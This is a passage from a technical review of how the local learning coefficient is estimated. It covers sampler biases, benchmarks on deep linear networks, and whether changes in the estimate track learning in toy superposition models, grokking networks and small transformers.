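| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, noise subtracted | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The networks seem to become steadily more complex when the checkpoint is the reference, but steadily simpler when the path minimum is the reference or when the uncorrected variance is used. The corrected variance falls and then rises. All of these curves come from the same training runs, and the three mean-loss curves also come from the same sampled losses.

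The standard estimator, which uses the checkpoint as its reference, is negative until the ninth epoch. Its value of −3,161 at epoch 1 means the sampled networks had a loss about 0.32 lower than the checkpoint's. The sampler was continuing the training rather than measuring how fast the loss rises near a solution. As training progresses, the sampler can lower the loss by less, which alone would make the estimate rise.

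Using the final minimum as a fixed reference keeps the estimate positive, but the curve then includes the ordinary decline in training loss. At nβ = 10,000, a decline of 0.01 lowers the estimate by 100.

In all five networks, the corrected variance fell by 86% to 88% from epoch 1 to its minimum, between epochs 37 and 49, then rose by 29% to 39% by epoch 100. The uncorrected variance does not show this late rise because the noise shrinks during training. Between epochs 40 and 100, the noise fell by about 290 and the corrected variance rose by about 48, so the uncorrected variance fell by about 242. Noise made up 55% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 78% at epoch 40 and 59% at epoch 100.

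That doesn't make the corrected curve a measurement of the LLC. Cai repeated the sampling at three epochs with four localisation widths, each a multiple of the typical size of the network's parameters:

| Relative width | Corrected variance, epoch 40 | Corrected variance, epoch 100 | Late change, corrected | Late change, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 70 | +6 | −346 |
| 1 | 180 | 228 | +48 | −242 |
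| 2 | 463 | 564 | +101 | −8 |
| 4 | 840 | 894 | +53 | +76 |

Making the region eight times wider raised the corrected estimate at epoch 40 thirteenfold. The pattern over training was more robust, with the corrected variance falling between epochs 1 and 40 and rising between epochs 40 and 100 in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width. But at the largest width the uncorrected variance also rose on average, so the contrast between the two variance curves depends on the width.

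Cai also tried to remove the effect of the slope by computing the full gradient at each of the three checkpoints and subtracting the straight-line change in loss it predicted. On average, the remainder did not rise late in training at any width, and it rose in only three of the 20 combinations. At the standard width, the original late rise of 48 combined a fall of 65 in the remainder, a fall of 167 in the variance due to the slope, and a rise of 280 in their interaction term. The interaction term is so large that the subtraction doesn't cleanly separate slope from curvature. He therefore interprets the corrected variance as a diagnostic at a stated scale, which may not follow the network's true geometry.

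The sampler's typical distance from the checkpoint is another sign that its settings influenced the results. At the three epochs, this distance was within about 1% of the localisation width, which is almost exactly what the pull would produce on a completely flat loss. So for most parameters, γ rather than the data determined how far the sampler moved.

The experiment can't identify the best of the five curves, because it covers one small network design on one task, Cai used a conventional fixed step size without calibrating it for these networks, and the true LLC is unknown at every checkpoint. It does show that changing the estimator can reverse the direction of a complexity curve, even when the first estimator gives the same direction for all five random seeds, so repeating a training run doesn't protect against an error that affects every run in the same way.

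### Deep linear networks with known answers

Large networks with known LLCs provide a better test of accuracy. In *From Global to Local*, Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland built this benchmark from deep linear networks, whose LLCs can be calculated with Aoyagi's formula. They generated networks in four sizes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, with up to 40 layers. For each of 100 problems, they started a sampler at a solution with a known LLC, ran it for 50,000 steps and used only the last 10% of the steps. They used a dataset of n = 1 million examples and set the inverse temperature to its theoretical value, n/log n, which is about 72,400.

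Even exact sampling would leave some random error, because the estimate depends on which examples are in the dataset. A theorem of Watanabe's, restated by Hitchcock and Hoogland, bounds the variance of the estimate at about λ/(2 log n) when the model can represent the true distribution. For an LLC of 100 and a million examples, that gives a standard deviation of at most 1.9, before adding the sampler's errors.

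The comparison included ordinary SGLD and four alternatives. RMSProp-SGLD adds preconditioning, and Adam-SGLD also averages the gradients over time. SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum, so the sampler tends to keep moving in the same direction.

Every sampler could reach an average relative error of about zero at some step size, and the samplers differed mainly in how wide the range of usable step sizes was. At the step sizes where ordinary SGLD was accurate, a significant fraction of its runs failed numerically and returned no estimate. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD were accurate over a wider range, and their estimates varied less from problem to problem. Their advantage was clear in networks of a million parameters or more and less clear at 100,000 parameters.

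Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD because its failures are easy to see. When the step size is too large, its estimates rise to many times the maximum possible LLC, which is half the parameter count, and the loss trace has large spikes. Adam-SGLD degrades gradually, so a user who doesn't know the true LLC might not notice.

They also tested one attention head, a component of a transformer, in a four-layer language model. RMSProp-SGLD gave more consistent LLC curves than SGLD over a thirtyfold range of step sizes, and its curves had fewer spikes. No one knows the true LLC of an attention head, so this is evidence that the estimates are stable, not that they are accurate.

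The errors also depend on the kind of solution. In a separate test on smaller networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland compared the most degenerate solutions with randomly generated ones, which are usually less degenerate. Ordinary SGLD was accurate at the random solutions but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones, and a larger step size mainly caused more numerical failures. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD systematically overestimated the LLC at the random solutions, which Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. It is unknown whether they would also do best at 100 million parameters, because the exact LLC at random solutions is too hard to compute for large networks.

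Deep linear networks are a favourable case because each chain starts at an exact minimum, which rules out error from a slope, and because their solutions lack the more extreme forms of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of independent directions that leave the set of solutions. In other networks it can be lower, as it is for the loss w⁴, which has one such direction but an LLC of 1/4.

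### When errors cancel along a training run

Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that many applications need only relative changes in the LLC, for example between checkpoints, so getting the order right matters more than the absolute values. They measured how often each sampler put a pair of networks in the right order. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD ranked networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values, so an inaccurate estimate can still be useful for ranking.

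This is a reasonable defence when the error is the same at every checkpoint. If every estimate is 20% too low, or 50 too high, the curve keeps its shape and its turning points stay where they were. Using the same settings and random seed at every checkpoint helps keep the error constant. But several of the errors above depend on properties of the network that change during training.

The slope is the clearest example. Suppose that a network's curved directions contribute exactly 60 throughout training, and the gradient shrinks along directions that are otherwise flat. With the language model's settings (nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100), perfect sampling would give:

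| Length of the gradient | Mean-loss estimate | Variance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.6 | 102.4 |
| 1 | 55.3 | 64.7 |
| 0.3 | 59.6 | 60.4 |

One curve more than triples and the other falls by 41%, although the curvature never changes. Both level off as the gradient approaches zero. An observer could easily mistake this plateau for the end of a developmental stage.

Changes in curvature do not cancel either. If training makes the steepest directions steeper, the step-size error grows and the estimate rises, even though steepness has no effect on the true coefficient. The localising pull also has less effect in steeper directions, which raises the estimate further. In the MNIST experiment, the localisation width was proportional to the size of the parameters, so parameter growth would also change the scale of the measurement.

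Errors that depend on degeneracy can distort the size of a change in the LLC between two checkpoints and still leave their ranking correct. For example, if a network moves from a typical solution to a highly degenerate one, the true LLC falls. Ordinary SGLD would exaggerate the fall by underestimating the final LLC, and RMSProp-SGLD would exaggerate it by overestimating the initial LLC.

The defence is weakest for the MNIST networks, where the ranking depends on the estimator. The standard estimator ranks the three epochs 1, 40, 100 from simplest to most complex. The path minimum, the final minimum and the uncorrected variance all give 100, 40, 1, and the corrected variance gives 40, 100, 1.

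Comparisons are safer between neighbouring checkpoints late in training, when the gradient is small and the curvature changes little from one to the next. It also helps to compute both a mean-loss and a variance estimate. If the curvature stays the same, a change in slope moves the two in opposite directions, so it can't explain a rise or fall in both. In Cai's networks, the standard estimator and the corrected variance both increase on average between epochs 40 and 100 at all four widths. But the rise disappeared when he tried to subtract the slope, so agreement between the two estimators is useful evidence but not conclusive.

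## Does the estimate follow learning in small networks whose solutions are known?

For most networks, nobody knows the true LLC or exactly what the network has learned, so it is hard to tell whether a change in the estimate reflects a real change in either. Two small networks are easier to check because researchers have worked out what their solutions look like and, in some cases, the exact LLC. One is trained to compress six numbers into two and then recover them. The other learns modular addition, the standard task for studying grokking.

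### Six features in two dimensions

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022. It compresses a list of numbers, called features, into a shorter list and then reconstructs the original. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. This works when features are sparse, meaning each is usually zero, because they rarely interfere with each other.

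Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a version with six features and two hidden dimensions. In each input, one randomly chosen feature has a value between 0 and 1 and the others are zero. The output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where x is the input, W is a 2 × 6 matrix of weights, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. If two arrows are less than 90° apart, activating one feature produces a false signal in the other's output. At 90° or more the signal is zero or negative, and ReLU removes it.

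Four arrows of length 1 at right angles therefore reconstruct four features perfectly, but the network omits the other two. The loss is 1/9, or about 0.111, because a third of the inputs contain an omitted feature and the average square of a feature's value is 1/3. Five evenly spaced arrows are only 72° apart, so neighbours interfere and the reconstructions are slightly inaccurate. The loss is still lower, at 0.069, because the network omits only one feature.

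Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons like these are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. They calculated the exact LLC for three of them:

| Solution | Output for the sixth feature | Loss | Exact LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | always 0 | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias | always 1/12 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | approximate reconstruction | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

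The network has 18 parameters (12 weights and six biases). Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the network's output, so the data can constrain at most 17 directions, which gives the hexagon an LLC of half that number, 8.5. In the plain pentagon, the sixth arrow can also move within a small region, and its bias can take a range of negative values. These three extra free directions lower the LLC to 7.

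In the middle row, the network always outputs 1/12 for the sixth feature, which is that feature's average value. This lowers the loss by only 1/144, but it fixes the values of all three free parameters, so the LLC rises by 1.5. The LLC rises by the same amount when the network goes from the plain pentagon to the hexagon and learns to represent the sixth feature. If the network learned the constant first and the feature afterwards, the exact LLC would not change when it learned the feature.

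### Opposing staircases

Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples for 4,500 epochs and estimated the LLC throughout. The loss stayed on a plateau while the network was near one critical point, then dropped as it moved to the next. The estimated LLC jumped up at each drop, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". In one sequence, the network moved from variants of the square to the pentagon, and then to the pentagon with a positive bias. In 400 more runs started from other positions, plateaus with lower loss again had higher estimated LLCs.

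The estimates ranked solutions more accurately than they measured their complexity. For the most degenerate solutions, the sampler returned negative estimates unless it was tuned further, but the ranking was still correct. Most of the observed transitions were between variants of the square solution, where the loss is not smooth enough for the standard theory to apply directly.

The theory did well in a separate test with Bayesian learning. For each sample size, Chen and colleagues generated ten datasets, sampled from the posterior, and counted how many samples were closest to each polygon. The free energy formula predicted that the hexagon would overtake the pentagon at about 600 examples, and in the samples it did so between 600 and 700. But they never saw gradient descent go from the pentagon to the hexagon, and they think it may do so only rarely. They hypothesize that each transition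 in training has an underlying Bayesian transition, which doesn't require every Bayesian transition to appear in training. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for most of the transitions they observed and is inconclusive for two.

These experiments are good evidence that the LLC changes when a network learns something new. Neubauer and Assis reproduced the results before extending the measurements to a wide range of sparsities. However, Chen and colleagues started the training runs in their main experiment close to a square to make transitions easier to see, so we can't tell from those runs how often ordinary runs have clean transitions. The drops were also visible in the loss, so the LLC was not needed to find them. The experiments included no runs in which the network learned nothing new, so we can't tell whether the LLC would change then too.

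### When there is no clean jump

A test posted on an online forum in 2026 looked at this last problem in the same kind of model. It used 20 networks that differed only in their random seeds, with each feature zero 70% of the time (a sparsity of 0.7). The event to detect was a jump from about 1.81 to 2.00 in the effective rank of the weights, which measures how evenly they use the two hidden dimensions. Only about a quarter of the runs had a clear plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the estimated LLC was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run, which agrees with Chen and colleagues.

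The results at a sparsity of 0.3 were less favourable. Features are then active so often that the network keeps only two, one for each dimension, and there is no jump in rank. Yet the estimated LLC drifted about three times as much over training as it did at 0.7. At 0.7, the features emerged at around step 700, but the LLC did not change measurably until the later jump in rank, so the estimate did not show when the network learned them.

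This is a single forum post, and only about five of its 20 runs had clean jumps, so it can't establish how often the LLC fails. The comparison between sparsities also has weaknesses. Denser inputs tend to produce larger losses, and the estimator multiplies a difference in loss by nβ, so part of the extra drift may be a matter of scale. The network also still has to learn two features at 0.3. But the test includes a control that the original experiments lacked, and its result is reason enough not to treat drift alone as a sign of new structure. The test does support a more specific pattern, a rise in the LLC at clean jumps.

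The measured timing of a transition can depend on the method used to find it. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 60 toy models of superposition to test whether changes in free energy predict the time between transitions. Lakkapragada defined a transition as any stretch in which the smoothed loss fell by at least 10% of its total decline. The line fitted to free energy change and time between transitions sloped upwards, but a simpler method without smoothing had given a downward slope. Lakkapragada judged the experiment inconclusive.

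### Modular addition and its exact LLC

Modular addition wraps around at some number p, as hours do on a clock. If p is 7, then 5 + 4 = 2. There are p² pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can train a network on some of them and use the rest to test whether it has learned the rule. Earlier researchers analyzed a one-layer transformer trained on this task and found that it added the numbers using sines and cosines, much like adding angles on a circle.

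Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, derived the exact LLC for a simpler network with two layers. Its input x has d = 2p entries, all zero except for two ones that mark the numbers to be added. Each of the K hidden units computes a weighted sum of the input, squares it and passes the result to the p outputs. A single unit contributes

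v (w · x)²,

where w is a list of d input weights and v is a list of p output weights. The whole network therefore has K(d + p) parameters. However, doubling w and dividing v by four leaves the contribution unchanged, so each unit has one redundant direction. If there are no others, the LLC is

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

With p = 7, d = 14 and 10 hidden units, λ = 10 × 20/2 = 100. Half the parameter count is 10 × 21/2 = 105, so λ is lower by 5, or one half for each hidden unit. This gap is much smaller than in the linear networks described earlier, where extra hidden units added only a fraction of their parameter count to λ. The formula applies to typical solutions in networks that are too narrow to represent every quadratic function.

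For modular addition, even 100 is slightly too high. Every input has exactly one 1 in each half, so adding a constant to all the weights in the first half of w and subtracting it from those in the second half also leaves the output unchanged. This second redundancy subtracts another 0.5 per unit, so the LLC is at most 95.

### Why generalising should lower the LLC

Once a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the competing solutions differ in free energy mainly through the term λ log n, where λ is the LLC, so the solution with the lower LLC is favoured. Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising solution with a lower one. This seems plausible, because a memorising network has to store a separate answer for each pair of numbers, and the number of pairs grows as p². A network that has learned the rule needs to store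 only a position on the circle for each of the p numbers.

Researchers had already found this difference in scaling in experiments from 2023. They trained some networks on modular addition and others on a random operation that assigned an arbitrary answer to each pair, so the networks could only memorise it. The estimated LLC grew in proportion to p in the networks that learned addition and roughly to p² in those that memorised. Among networks of the same design, those that memorised had higher estimates at the sizes where the two could be compared. The researchers trusted the memorisation results most for p up to 25, because larger tables were harder for the networks to fit.

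Cullen and colleagues' exact formulas do not predict the fall so clearly. They describe memorisation as an early phase in which the hidden layer barely changes from its random starting values, while the output weights fit the training data. For their main experiment, with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give:

| Solution | Formula | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,783 |
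| Memorising, upper bound | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Generalising, all hidden units in use | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

The memorising formula treats the hidden weights as fixed and counts only output weights, while the generalising formula counts both. The higher values from the generalising formula therefore don't show that the LLC would rise when the network generalises. The last value is also too high, because it implies that the data constrain 161,792 directions, but the complete addition table has only 148,877 output values.

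Cullen and colleagues describe the generalising formula as a reference value and say the network may effectively use fewer hidden units than it has. For the formula's value to fall below the upper bound for memorising, the network would have to use no more than 343 of its 1,024 units, about a third, and they don't show that it does. The exact formulas therefore add little to the case for a fall, which depends on the free energy argument and on measurement.

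### The measured curves

In the main experiment, Cullen and colleagues trained the network from 100 random seeds, typically using 40% of the pairs for training. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for a long time. During this delay, the average estimated LLC rose to a peak. It then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply, and levelled off later than that accuracy did. The LLC curve resembled the loss curve for unseen pairs, although the sampler used only training data.

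This is stronger evidence than the staircases in the toy model of superposition, because training accuracy hardly changed while the LLC moved. A similar pattern appeared in two runs of the 2023 experiments, which used a sampler restricted to directions perpendicular to the gradient. That restriction reduces the slope error described in the previous section. In Cullen and colleagues' curves, a shrinking gradient would push the standard estimate up, so it might explain part of the rise but not the fall. A decrease in curvature could contribute to the fall, since the localising pull suppresses the contribution of low-curvature directions.

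In the published curves, the peak comes before the jump in test accuracy. But these curves are averages over seeds, and networks may grok at different times, so the peak may not come first in every run. Cullen and colleagues also didn't use the peak to predict when, or whether, a particular network would generalise. To use it as an early warning, an observer would have to recognise the peak when the curve had only just started to turn down.

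The general shape stayed the same across changes to p, hidden-layer width, learning rate and weight decay. Cullen and colleagues also measured the severity of grokking, which they define as the average gap between training and test accuracy over the whole run, counting only runs that end with at least 95% test accuracy. A network that memorised the training data at once and jumped from 0% to 100% test accuracy halfway through would score about 0.5. Higher learning rates reduced the severity and the height of the LLC peak. The researchers suggest that higher rates steer training away from the more complex memorising solutions, but acknowledge that this is an interpretation. A higher learning rate can also speed up training, which would reduce the average gap in a run of fixed length.

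These experiments lack curves from networks that memorise and never generalise. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition with p = 53, of which 168 grokked, but measured the LLC only in those 168, before and after grokking. Measuring it in the other 332 could have shown whether the estimate also falls when test accuracy does not change.

Lakkapragada used the 168 runs to test whether the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the memorising and generalising solutions, an idea taken from chemistry. The trend went in the expected direction, but the fit was weak. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the two states, which can be high or low whatever the difference in their free energy. Lakkapragada leaves estimating that barrier to future work.

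### Complexity can rise or fall when a network learns

The toy model of superposition becomes more complex as it learns, while the modular addition network becomes simpler. The free energy can explain this difference. In the superposition model, learning a new feature reduces the loss but requires the network to fix more parameters. In modular addition, the network already has a training loss close to zero because it relies on a memorised table. The new solution that replaces this table can barely improve the fit, but it can be simpler.

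Small transformers can show the same kind of decline. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* reports that the LLC of a transformer trained on an algorithmic task decreased as the model learned more structured solutions, such as dividing the work between its attention heads.

An alarm that responds only to increases in complexity would therefore miss grokking and might go off during memorisation. An alarm that responds to changes in either direction would catch both cases, but ordinary drift would be more likely to trigger it. A network could also learn one function while simplifying another, so that the two changes cancel and the curve stays flat.

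### Does the estimate have the right size?

Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC at the end of training grew linearly with both p and the number of hidden units, as their formula predicts. They could test only the trend, because changing the sampler's settings altered the estimates by orders of magnitude. An estimator that only counted parameters would also have passed this test, because it would show almost the same trend. At p = 53, the formula gives 79 per hidden unit, and half the parameter count gives 79.5.

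The LLC grew with width even though networks of every width tested eventually generalised, so networks with the same ability ended up with very different LLCs. In the 2023 experiments, which used a different design, the estimate increased only slightly with network size. The networks trained with the largest value of p in those experiments had learned between four and seven separate circuits for addition, yet their estimates were within about 10% of one another. In those networks, the estimate followed the task more closely than the number of circuits, so it could easily fail to show when a network learns a spare circuit for something it can already do.

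Lakkapragada compared the estimate with theory in simpler models. The two agreed best in linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units, where the theoretical value is 100r − 0.5r². A curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3r − 0.429r², which has the right shape, though the coefficients are 13% to 14% too small. Matching this shape is a harder test than matching a straight line. Half the parameter count would give the line 100r, and the estimates curved away from it, as the theory predicts.

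The estimates were less accurate for polynomials. A polynomial of degree k is a regular model with k + 1 coefficients, so its LLC should be (k + 1)/2. Lakkapragada fitted 500 data points with polynomials of degree up to 1,000, and the estimates were below the theoretical values. They were lowest when the inputs came from the narrowest range, −0.5 to 0.5. Two polynomials that agree on any interval have the same coefficients, so Lakkapragada's suggestion that different polynomials can be identical on a limited range is wrong.

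A more likely explanation is that many coefficients hardly affect the output. On the narrowest range, changing the coefficient of x¹⁰ by 1 produces a mean squared change in the output of only about 0.00000005, so that direction is effectively flat to a sampler working at a finite scale. The 500 data points also can't constrain all 1,001 coefficients.

Lakkapragada also trained nonlinear autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, using data with r underlying dimensions and networks with a bottleneck of size r. The estimated LLC rose almost perfectly linearly with r. No exact value is available for comparison, and the parameter count of these networks also rises linearly with r, so the result doesn't show whether the estimate tracked the dimension of the data or the number of parameters.

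Lakkapragada also briefly mentions an experiment in which a wide ReLU network that memorised a sine-wave task had a lower estimated LLC than a linear model that generalised. The linear model received sine waves as its inputs and had far less redundancy. Although the estimated LLC falls when a single network moves from memorising to generalising during grokking, a lower LLC doesn't necessarily mean better generalisation when comparing networks of different designs.

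## Do changes in the estimate coincide with new abilities in transformers?

A transformer trained on text learns many skills in a single run, and its exact LLC is not known at any checkpoint. Researchers can still compare the estimated LLC with measurements of the network's behavior and internal structure. The most detailed comparison is in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, where Hoogland and colleagues followed the two small transformers whose sampler settings appear above. The language model trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The regression model trained for 500,000 steps on synthetic sequences of numbers.

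### Dividing training into stages

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout each run, smoothed the curve slightly and looked for plateaus where it briefly levels off. Each plateau marks the boundary between two stages. The idea comes from the Bayesian competition between basins. If a network stays near one solution for a while before moving to the next, its complexity should level off before changing again.

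To find plateaus automatically, they computed the slope of the smoothed LLC curve against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. The slope is zero at a peak or trough. If the curve rises, slows down and rises again, the slope may never reach zero, so they also accepted points where the curve is flattest and its slope is below a chosen tolerance.

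This gave five stages for the language model:

| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learned which token usually follows the current one (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learned common sequences of three or four tokens (n-grams) |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Formed previous-token heads |
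| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Formed induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

The model's predictions came closest to the bigram frequencies of the training text at the first boundary, around step 900. The model also began to use token order at that point. Erasing its positional information barely changed the loss before the boundary but raised it afterwards. A model needs this information to learn n-grams, such as the pieces "L", "in" and "ux" that make up "Linux".

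### Induction heads

Stages LM3 and LM4 involve attention heads, components that let a transformer copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Two kinds of head can work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" then appears again.

1. A previous-token head in the first layer has added to each token a record of the token before it, so the earlier "urs" carries the information that it followed "D".
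2. An induction head in the second layer searches for an earlier token that followed "D" and finds "urs".
3. The induction head copies "urs" to the output as its prediction.

The same procedure works for names that never appeared in the training data. It is a simple form of in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of the input to improve predictions without changing any parameters.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that induction heads form abruptly, during the same part of training when in-context learning improves. One-layer models never form them and never become much better at in-context learning. Barez and colleagues describe a further causal test, in which researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could carry out both steps of an induction head's computation. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lack.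 Induction heads are a good test for a complexity measure because researchers can check the ability and the mechanism separately.

In the language model, the heads that later formed part of the induction circuit increasingly attended to the previous token during stages LM3 and LM4. Induction heads and in-context learning both developed during LM4. Hoogland and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The estimated LLC rose by 8.62 during LM4, so its change coincided with both developments.

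However, the circuit had started to form much earlier. The second-layer heads began to read from the first-layer heads near the start of LM2, before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that this connection strengthened gradually from about step 2,000 and that its slope changed at around step 8,500, which is also the LLC boundary between LM3 and LM4. That boundary comes thousands of steps after the connection began to form.

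### The regression model

Each sequence for the regression model contains eight pairs (x, y), where x is a list of four numbers and y is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The weights differ between sequences, so the model has to infer them from the earlier pairs in the same sequence.

| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
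| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned the best prediction without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to infer the weights from context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Specialised in typical inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Specialised further |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

The weights average zero across sequences, so the best prediction without context is zero, and the model's outputs shrank towards zero during LR1. In-context learning then appeared during LR2, when the estimate rose by far the most. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are also clearly visible in the loss, unlike the language model's boundaries. The language model is therefore better evidence that an LLC curve can reveal something the loss curve doesn't.

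### When the estimate falls

The Bayesian transitions that inspired the method go from a simple solution to a more complex one with a lower loss. In LM3, however, the loss and the estimated LLC both fell. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may explain this, but leave the question open.

The sampler could also have caused a fall as small as 1.57. If the gradient's length grew from 1 to 1.15 along otherwise flat directions, the slope error described earlier would lower the estimate by about 1.5 without any change in curvature. LM3's appearance in all five training runs doesn't rule this out, because the error could affect every run in the same way.

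The estimate falls much further in the regression model. During LR3 and LR4, the model kept improving slightly on typical sequences but became worse at in-context learning on unusually large inputs. In a more detailed test, one such decline occurred between steps 75,000 and 130,000. Most of that decline therefore happened before LR4, the stage in which the estimate fell furthest.

A change inside the network may explain part of the fall. The model's last layer-normalisation module rescales each of 64 internal dimensions by a learned weight. Many of these weights went to zero, so the network ended up computing its output from only a handful of the dimensions, even though its training included no weight decay or other explicit penalty. When a weight is zero, the parameters that take that dimension as input have little or no effect on the output, so they can vary more freely and the LLC falls.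 An ordinary direction in parameter space contributes 1/2 to the LLC, so a total fall of 56.4 would correspond to about 113 directions becoming free.

Hoogland and colleagues present this explanation as a conjecture. They have not shown that the weights are close enough to zero for the theoretical argument to apply, or that these weights account for the whole fall. If the explanation is right, the fall in the estimate reflected a real change in mechanism but was a false alarm for new functions, since the model gained no known ability and lost some robustness.

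In the algorithmic transformers from the previous section, changes in mechanism were more clearly separate from changes in ability. One with a single attention head learned to sort lists of numbers with 100% accuracy by about step 100. Its estimated LLC fell at around step 1,000, as its weights formed a more regular pattern, while accuracy stayed the same. A reorganisation also didn't always lower the estimate. In a two-head version trained on noisy data, the heads settled into opposite roles without a drop in the LLC.

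### Stages without a match and changes without a boundary

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the estimate during either model's final stage. In the regression model, the estimate rose by 3.56 over that stage, less than the standard deviation of 4.2 across repeated estimates with different random seeds for the sampler. In the language model, the final stage split into further stages in three of the five training runs, but they draw no conclusions from this because the late estimates are noisy.

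They also trained a one-layer language model. Like the two-layer model, it reached its best bigram score, began to use token positions and started to improve on n-grams at step 900. But for the one-layer model, this was the second LLC boundary. The estimate had already peaked at around step 400 and then fallen, and they did not investigate why.

Some changes in behaviour happen within a stage rather than at a boundary between stages. Early in LR2, the regression model became better at using the first few pairs in a sequence but temporarily worse at using the later ones. At about step 23,000, it stopped improving on the later pairs but continued to improve on the first few. Its performance on moderately unusual inputs also got worse and then recovered within LR2. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the appearance of in-context learning, to produce separate stages, so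 a flat stretch of the curve doesn't mean that the model learned nothing.

### How strong is the evidence from the stages?

The stages cover the whole of training, so any change in behaviour must happen during one of them. The formation of induction heads during a stage is therefore not evidence for the method. Changes that started or ended close to a boundary are useful evidence, as the bigram score and the use of token positions did at step 900.

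Even matches at boundaries can occur by chance. If a change is equally likely to happen at any point between steps 100 and 50,000 on a logarithmic scale, it has a 13% chance of falling within 10% of one of the language model's four boundaries. With ten unrelated measurements, each with one such change, the chance of at least one match is about 75%. Hoogland and colleagues tracked many measurements, including n-gram scores, attention patterns, connections between heads and performance on unusual inputs. This doesn't mean their matches are accidental, and several changes together at step 900 are more convincing than one. But those changes aren't independent evidence, because a model has to use token positions to predict n-grams.

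The researchers set the stage boundaries using the LLC curve alone, which is a strength of the study. But they searched for matching changes afterwards, and the boundaries depended on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and the use of a logarithmic time scale. Once they had made these choices, a program could find the stages without further human judgement.

The tolerance matters at boundaries where the estimate moves in the same direction on both sides, since the curve has no peak or trough there. Four of the eight boundaries in the two models are like this, including the well-matched one at step 900. The time scale also matters at these boundaries. A rise of 0.001 per training step is a slope of 0.9 on the logarithmic scale at step 900, but 17 at step 17,000. On a linear scale, the same late rise would look much flatter and could more easily count as a plateau.

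The stages in the estimated curve were reproducible across runs. All five language models had stages LM1 to LM4, and all five regression models had LR1 to LR5, with very little variation between them. But the detailed matches to structure and behaviour come mainly from one run of each type of model, so the agreement between runs supports the stage boundaries more strongly than their interpretation.

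Hoogland and colleagues did not measure a false alarm rate. One way to do so would be to compare how much behaviour changes near LLC boundaries with how much it changes near randomly chosen steps, using a list of measurements fixed in advance. They describe their results as suggestive evidence of a link between degeneracy and development, and say that a causal connection remains to be established. That is a fair description of what the experiments support. (They also report that standard Hessian measures miss most of the regression model's boundaries.)

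### Measuring one component or one kind of data

A single number for the whole network can't show which part changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced two ways to narrow the measurement. A weight-refined LLC lets the sampler change only one component's parameters, such as those of a single attention head. A data-refined LLC computes the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code, instead of the full training mixture. The two can be combined.

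The refined values don't add up to the LLC of the whole network. In the model y = abx with a true slope of 6, changing either a or b alone gives an LLC of 1/2, so the two values add up to 1. The whole model's LLC is only 1/2, because a change in one parameter can cancel a change in the other. If the true slope is zero, the sum at a = b = 0 is instead smaller than the whole model's LLC, which is still 1/2, because changing one parameter alone has no effect and both refined values are zero.

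Wang and colleagues applied the method to the 16 attention heads of a two-layer language model of the same design. The heads' curves were similar early in training but later diverged. An algorithm grouped the curves by shape and height, and the groups matched types of head, such as previous-token heads and induction heads, that the researchers had identified in other ways. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, generally ended with lower values than heads that had memorised many token sequences. A head with a low value can therefore have a useful and general ability.

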